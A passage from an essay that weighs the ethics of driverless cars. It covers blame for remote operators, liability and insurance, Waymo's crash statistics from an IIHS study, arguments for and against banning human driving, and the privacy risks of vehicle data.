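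LaBossiere remarks in passing that there are humans behind "self-driving" taxis. Operators do employ remote workers, but these workers don't usually drive the cars. When a lane is blocked, for example, a Waymo car can send a request for help to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a route. Waymo says its software remains in control and can reject the suggestion.

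A remote worker's responsibility depends on what they do. When police in Dallas used a remote-controlled robot to kill a suspect in 2016, LaBossiere argued that the ethics were the same as for a conventional weapon, because a human operator directly controlled the robot. By this reasoning, a remote worker who steers a taxi is its driver. A worker who only advises the car, and wrongly says that a junction is clear, could share the blame for a resulting crash. A worker whom the car never contacted would not be to blame.

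Private owners seem the hardest to blame. If LaBossiere had bought the self-driving truck he hoped for, he could have been at fault for neglecting its brakes or refusing a safety update, but hardly for a decision its software made while he was reading in the back. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin nevertheless think that users could fairly share the financial cost, because everyone who uses such a car exposes others to a small risk, and it is mostly chance whose car kills someone. They therefore favour making users pay collectively, through a tax or compulsory insurance.

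### Paying and blaming

In Times Higher Education's *Kant is my co-driver*, Alan Ryan considers the programmer, the manufacturer and the people who maintain the car's data network, and finds it unclear which of them should be liable. One answer he mentions is no-fault insurance, which pays victims without requiring proof that anyone did wrong. An injured pedestrian would then no longer need to hire experts to examine a company's software.

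It would also leave out answerability, the duty to explain what one did and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that some philosophers focus on this instead. A company can pay in full without explaining anything. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside dragged a woman about twenty feet along a San Francisco street after a human driver had knocked her into its path. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal regulators. Compensating the woman could not have made up for that, because the company also owed the public an honest account.

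Civil courts partly combine the questions of who is to blame and who must pay. The *Benavides* jury divided responsibility by percentage before it worked out who owed what, and punitive damages are meant to punish. But a settlement can end a claim for money without anyone deciding who was at fault. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after her death. Vasquez's criminal case took more than five years to finish, and her guilty plea didn't determine Uber's share of the blame.

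## Whether people should accept machine drivers

LaBossiere wants a driverless car partly because he hates driving and gets lost, which is a reason only for people like him. He also wants one because he thinks humans drive drunk and distracted, and that gives everyone a reason to welcome a safer machine.

He explains the second reason more fully in *Implications of Driverless Cars Revisited* (2026), a February post that reworks an essay from 2015. He finds driving a waste of time, both boring and stressful. The stress comes from knowing that he could kill someone by accident, so he is as watchful on the road as he is at a shooting range. This makes his dislike of driving less selfish than it sounds, but plenty of people don't share it. Philosophy Talk's *Driverless Cars at the Moral Crossroads* (2017) agrees that humans are terrible drivers, yet describes a love of driving cars with a manual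 gearbox.

LaBossiere is "completely in favor of effective driverless cars". He says that if the promised safety "pans out", there will be fewer injuries, which is a moral good on utilitarian grounds, and he takes the "controversial position that fewer deaths are probably good." He also lists those who would lose money, including repair shops, hospitals, paid drivers and towns that depend on traffic fines.

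### Whether the cars have arrived

In the same post, LaBossiere doubts that any of this will happen soon. People have been promising him driverless cars for over a decade, and he says "the corner remains far away."

Self-driving cars have kept spreading, even if public attention has shifted to AI, as LaBossiere says in *Data Driven, Revisited*. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and now belongs to Google's parent company, was completing about 250,000 paid driverless trips a week in December 2025, according to USC Marshall's *The Driverless Future is Coming. Will a Safety Net Follow?* (2025). In September 2026 it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, based on state regulator data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3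 major US cities* (2026) reports that Waymo reached 14 cities that month when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. In late October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

LaBossiere, however, wanted a truck of his own that would drop him at the airport and drive itself home. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) points out that Waymo deploys its cars only in fleets. His scepticism now looks wrong about taxis, though it's still reasonable about the vehicle he hoped to buy.

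### What the crash figures show

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published a study in July 2026 comparing Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. CBT News reports that the study used 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024, and 222 billion miles of human driving over the same period. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the study covered San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

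Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. At those rates, Waymo had about 64 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 200.

The difference also depended on the kind of crash. *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. One would expect roughly this pattern from a careful driver surrounded by ordinary ones. Single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent, and injury crashes 81% less frequent.

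The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives two reasons for caution. Waymo's cars didn't use freeways during the study, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often travelled empty, so a collision could injure fewer people.

Empty cars also complicate the main figure. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If that were true of the miles in the study, 1.28 crashes per million miles would become about 2.56 per million miles with a passenger on board, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 68% to about 37%. The calculation is rough because it mixes different years and places. It is also a little unfair to Waymo, since human drivers make similar trips, such as when a parent drops off a child and drives home alone. But LaBossiere's ideal truck would drive home empty from the airport, and he imagines empty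 cars circling the block because it's cheaper than parking.

The study can't settle how often driverless cars kill people. Americans die in crashes at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so 50 million miles of average driving would lead to about 0.6 deaths. A fleet could easily cover that distance without killing anyone even if it were no safer than human drivers. If its true death rate were the same as theirs, its chance of a perfect record over N million miles would be

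e^(−0.012N)

which drops below 5% only at about 250 million miles. A fleet that did kill someone would need to drive further still to show that it was safer. A 2016 paper quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* estimated that proving reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Waymo had passed 100 million by December 2025.

LaBossiere compares self-driving cars with drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers in general, including sober ones. A car that is safer than the average driver should be safer than a drunk driver by a wider margin, but it may not be safer than LaBossiere if he is as vigilant as he says.

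Crooked Timber's *Bad drivers should have their cars driven by robots (now with link)* (2018) bases a proposal on this difference. The post assumes that 20% of drivers cause 80% of crashes, and that the same pattern holds among the rest. It concludes that 4% of drivers cause 96% of crashes, but the figure should be 36%, the sum of the two groups of bad drivers. The remaining 64% would then cause 4% of crashes, a sixteenth of the average rate per driver. Waymo's rate was about a third of the human average.

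Nobody measured those shares, and who crashes in a given year is partly luck. But if the shares are roughly right, getting drunk drivers to take robotaxis would make the roads much safer, while replacing good drivers might not help.

### What the figures justify

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin thinks the evidence already favours expanding the use of driverless cars quickly. In a New York Times article, which Schneier discussed in December 2025, he called them a "public health breakthrough". He compared the situation to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is working so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo. He relied on data that Waymo had released, covering nearly 100 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports that, by his analysis, Waymo's cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or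 death than human drivers.

One of the two writers of the book *Driving Intelligence* also compares the cars to a medical trial, but draws the opposite conclusion. He says that if a new drug had caused so many deaths, someone would have halted the trial. He isn't convinced by the reply that human drivers would have killed people anyway. Schneier found both arguments compelling.

Several of Schneier's readers disagreed, because a drug trial compares two groups. Deaths among patients taking a drug are not a reason to reject it if more patients die without it. This is a good answer to the argument as stated, but a better argument is that pedestrians who cross in front of a robotaxi haven't agreed to take part in a trial, as patients have. Slotkin's comparison also has a weakness, since trials usually assign treatments at random and Waymo chose where its cars would drive.

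Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record. He has a point, though people don't have to choose between self-driving cars and the current human record. Neil Buchanan, in Dorf on Law's *It's Not Just the Tech* (2026), asks "driverless cars instead of what?" and would rather see money go to public transport, which is already very safe. Cheaper changes to roads would also help. The University of Waterloo's *Self-driving cars and technology solutionism?* mentions narrower lanes, which make drivers more cautious and give pedestrians less road to cross.

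Buchanan also doubts that today's safety record will last. He says a driverless car limited to ten miles an hour and wrapped in padding would already be safe, so the danger depends on how much risk regulators let companies take to make money. He quotes an 8 July letter from the head of the federal road safety agency, which had documented a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. A car that blocks an ambulance may do serious harm that crash counts don't include.

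LaBossiere's worry about drunk drivers is a reason to prefer a machine driver to a drunk human, but his comparison leaves out other ways for drunk people to get home, such as a late-night bus.

### Whether driving could become wrong

LaBossiere would happily let a machine drive him, but he doesn't say in either post that anyone else must do the same. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that driving yourself could become as wrong as driving drunk. They set four conditions: driverless cars must be as easy to get as ordinary cars, cost about the same, serve people's purposes about as well, and put others at less risk of death and injury.

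Bhargava and Berkey argue from the principle that if two ways of reaching the same end are equally available, comparably effective and comparably burdensome, people must not choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk. Once the four conditions hold, driving yourself is the riskier way to travel. They would count even a 5 or 10% increase in risk as significant when it affects a large population.

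They think a similar principle explains why drunk driving is wrong. An anonymous reviewer suggested to them that it might instead be wrong because it's an improper way to operate a car, whereas sober driving isn't. But we call drunk driving improper largely because it's dangerous.

Their conditions don't hold yet, because they assume Level 5 cars and Waymo's cars work only in certain areas. But their principle applies to any means of travel. Someone in San Francisco who could cross town by robotaxi as cheaply and conveniently as by driving may already have a duty to take one, and someone with an excellent bus service may have a duty to take the bus. Most people can still cite cost or inconvenience, and may be able to for a long time.

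Bhargava and Berkey also think the state should ban the production, sale and purchase of new ordinary cars, for reasons similar to those for compulsory vaccination. Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, who made a submission from Monash University to Australia's National Transport Commission, think human driving itself should be illegal once machines are safer for third parties.

The philosopher William Ratoff objects to such a ban, citing John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. Ratoff takes "harm" to mean a violation of someone's rights. He accepts that we have a right not to be put at significant unnecessary risk, but he doesn't think a competent driver violates it. A jogger who could have used a treadmill at home might knock over a stranger on the pavement, but we don't say that she violated anyone's rights by going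 out, and we don't say it of someone who drives purely for fun either. If driving for fun is acceptable, Ratoff argues, so is driving yourself when a machine could drive you. He allows that using the machine might still be a moral duty, so he could accept Bhargava and Berkey's first conclusion and still reject a ban.

Much of this disagreement is about whether to measure the risk for a single driver, as Ratoff does, or across the population, as Bhargava and Berkey do. According to the IIHS figures, human drivers had 2.78 more crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars. For someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, that is one extra crash in about 36 years, and it may hurt nobody else. Across a million such drivers, it is nearly 28,000 extra crashes a year.

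Drink-driving law supports the population view, since we ban all drunk journeys even though most presumably end without a crash. Ratoff's argument therefore seems unlikely to justify driving yourself to work if safer cars become cheap and easy to get. It is more convincing for driving for fun. The purpose of that trip is to drive, which a driverless car can't do for you, so Bhargava and Berkey's principle doesn't rule it out.

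### The car as a spy

In 2014, LaBossiere worried mainly about the data driverless cars would collect. A driverless car has to sense everything around it, including vehicles, pedestrians, buildings and squirrels. He calls it a "super spy" that will presumably send what it gathers back to its makers, and he suspects that gathering data may be its main purpose.

He was nevertheless willing to sell his own travel data, because he had nothing to hide and anyone could already work out most of his movements from his public teaching schedule and race results. He also thought the data would be worth so little that even $20 a month might be a fair price. He added that other people justifiably see this differently, and that even those with nothing to hide have every right to keep such information from companies.

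That concession is wise, because data collection can harm drivers who have nothing to hide. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting drivers' precise locations and driving behaviour, sometimes every few seconds, and selling the data without proper consent. Some of the data went to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices or refuse cover, so a driver could pay more for insurance because he often braked hard. The settlement barred General Motors from giving such data to those agencies for five years.

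The drivers in that case didn't get LaBossiere's $20 a month, and many didn't know they had anything to sell. They were also driving ordinary cars. LaBossiere notes that our vehicles already send data to their makers, so refusing a driverless car wouldn't solve the privacy problem. A robotaxi passenger has even less bargaining power, since the company has to know where it picked her up and dropped her off.

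Driverless cars add a detailed record of the people outside them. LaBossiere's joke about "drive-by data lootings" refers to the cars that photographed streets for Google's maps. Between 2008 and 2010, those cars also collected data from unsecured Wi-Fi networks in the buildings they passed, which could include parts of people's emails. In 2013, Google paid $7 million to settle with 38 states and the District of Columbia. That same year, a federal appeals court refused to dismiss a lawsuit accusing the company of illegal wiretapping.

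These cases show that car makers and Google have misused data from vehicles, but not that Waymo does or that its cars exist mainly to collect data. The cars need cameras to drive, and they earn fares by carrying people. Still, stored footage can be used for other purposes. Police in San Francisco have served search warrants on Waymo for recordings from its cars. Such recordings could help the victim of a hit-and-run, and LaBossiere expects owners to use their cars' data to dispute unjust tickets. But police files may also come to include people who were just walking home when a taxi drove past.

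LaBossiere's bargain can't cover that person. A company could pay him for his own journeys, but it couldn't get the consent of everyone his truck passed, and he has no right to sell their consent for them. Protecting bystanders would take a rule about what companies may keep, such as a duty to delete street footage once they no longer need it to run the car safely or investigate a crash.
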